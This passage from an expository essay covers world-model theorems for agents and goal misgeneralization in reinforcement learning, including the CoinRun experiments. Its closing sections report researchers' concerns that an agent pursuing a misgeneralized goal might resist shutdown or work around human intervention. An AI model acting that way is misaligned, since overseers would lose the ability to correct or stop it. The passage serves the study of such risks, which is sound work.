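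Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that sometimes act at random. But the goals must still refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may need no world model. For example, if every state looks the same to the agent, knowing the transitions between states wouldn't help it achieve such goals.

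### Thermostats

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20°C and off above 22°C copes with open windows, sunshine and a room full of guests without predicting any of them. It therefore seems to contradict the title of Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues object that the paper's theorem shows much less than the title suggests, since the "model" could be a rule that takes the same action in every state.

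The thermostat shows that an agent can recover from many disturbances without a predictive model if the same simple response works for all of them. This doesn't contradict the newer theorems, because the thermostat doesn't meet their conditions. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep cooling a cold room. An agent that adapts to every such change would reverse its rule once it knew about the swap.

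A comment on the online post *Clarifying the agent like structure problem* discusses the more extreme case of a nuclear bomb, which reaches its end state from almost any starting point by brute force. The commenter suggests that a theorem might cover only systems whose actions depend on the starting situation. This would exclude the bomb but not the thermostat, which responds to the temperature.

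Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, defend a version of the older claim that includes thermostats. They count an agent as a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. They prove that an observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which change consistently as the agent receives new sensor readings. For example, "heating on" might be interpreted as the belief that the room is between 19°C and 22°C. This version is more general because it requires much less of a model. The model may be trivial, and it depends partly on what the observer counts as acceptable.

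### Where the information is

The DeepMind theorems prove that an observer can calculate probabilities from an agent's choices, but not that the agent uses those probabilities to choose. A designer with a perfect model could work out the best action for each of the observer's questions and save the answers in a table. The table would pass the observer's test, although no entry contains a probability and looking up an answer involves no prediction.

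Richens and colleagues accept this limit, claiming only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. A neural network's policy depends on its internal activity, so that activity must contain the information in some form. A network much smaller than the table might have to store the probabilities more directly to produce so many answers, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

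Experiments on a network's internal workings can provide more direct evidence. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match. This shows that the network used a representation of the current position, but Richens and colleagues reserve the term "world model" for something that also predicts how actions change the state.

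### Recovering competence without the intended goal

A world model predicts what an action will do, but it doesn't determine which outcome the agent pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a trained agent can fail when conditions change. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralization, it acts competently but pursues something other than the intended goal. This can happen even if the designers specified the reward correctly.

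A small grid world where the start and goal are fixed during training illustrates the difference. One agent memorises the route and gets stuck when the start moves. Another navigates well but still goes to the old location when the goal moves. Neither reaches the goal, so a test that counts only arrivals would not distinguish them. The agent in the icy maze, which went straight to the wrong goal because of policy confounding, behaved more like the second.

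To tell such cases apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a run τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

The first is the probability of the run if the agent is pursuing some goal R, averaged over the possible goals. The second is the probability of the run if the agent is a "device" that follows a fixed rule d without pursuing a goal. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or rule is in advance. If the reward is low and the first probability is higher than the second, the run counts as goal misgeneralization.

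The table shows the results, with every accessible square as a possible goal. A smaller negative logarithm means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that the agent is pursuing a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual start and goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old goal | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck after a new start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

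Langosco and colleagues also demonstrated goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The levels varied during training, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent had learned from the varied obstacles how to get through unfamiliar levels, but it had not learned to look for the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

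### Whether better recovery can make an agent more dangerous

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than capability failure, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while one that competently pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad states. They add that a highly advanced system might prevent its operators from shutting it down.

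Better recovery would make an agent more effective at harmful tasks as well as harmless ones, because repairing errors raises its chance of finishing a long task. An agent that treats human intervention as another disturbance might also try to work around it.

One objection is that accidents can be serious too. The stalled taxis in San Francisco had no harmful goal, but they delayed an ambulance and fire crews. Recovery also helps a well-directed agent undo damage, so making agents worse at it would remove a safeguard along with the risk. The argument better supports testing an agent's goals as well as its competence. The CoinRun results suggest that a little of the right variety in training can help, but the researchers knew which coincidence to remove. In a complex task, designers may not notice such a coincidence.

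It is also unclear how far the evidence from games extends to more capable agents. The CoinRun agent may have learned little more than to run right and jump, which would not help it get around an unfamiliar kind of barrier. Even its goal is hard to identify. The network that estimated future reward assigned its highest values to positions beside the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Such questions are hard to settle with the formal measure, because its result depends on which goals and rules the researchers consider plausible, and calculating it quickly becomes infeasible in large environments.

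Richens and colleagues suggest that extracting a capable agent's world model could make the agent safer, since people could use the model to check its plans. But their procedure assumes that the agent pursues the goals it is given, and goal misgeneralization violates that assumption. If the corridor agent stepped left regardless of its instructions, the observer would wrongly conclude that "forward" almost never fails.
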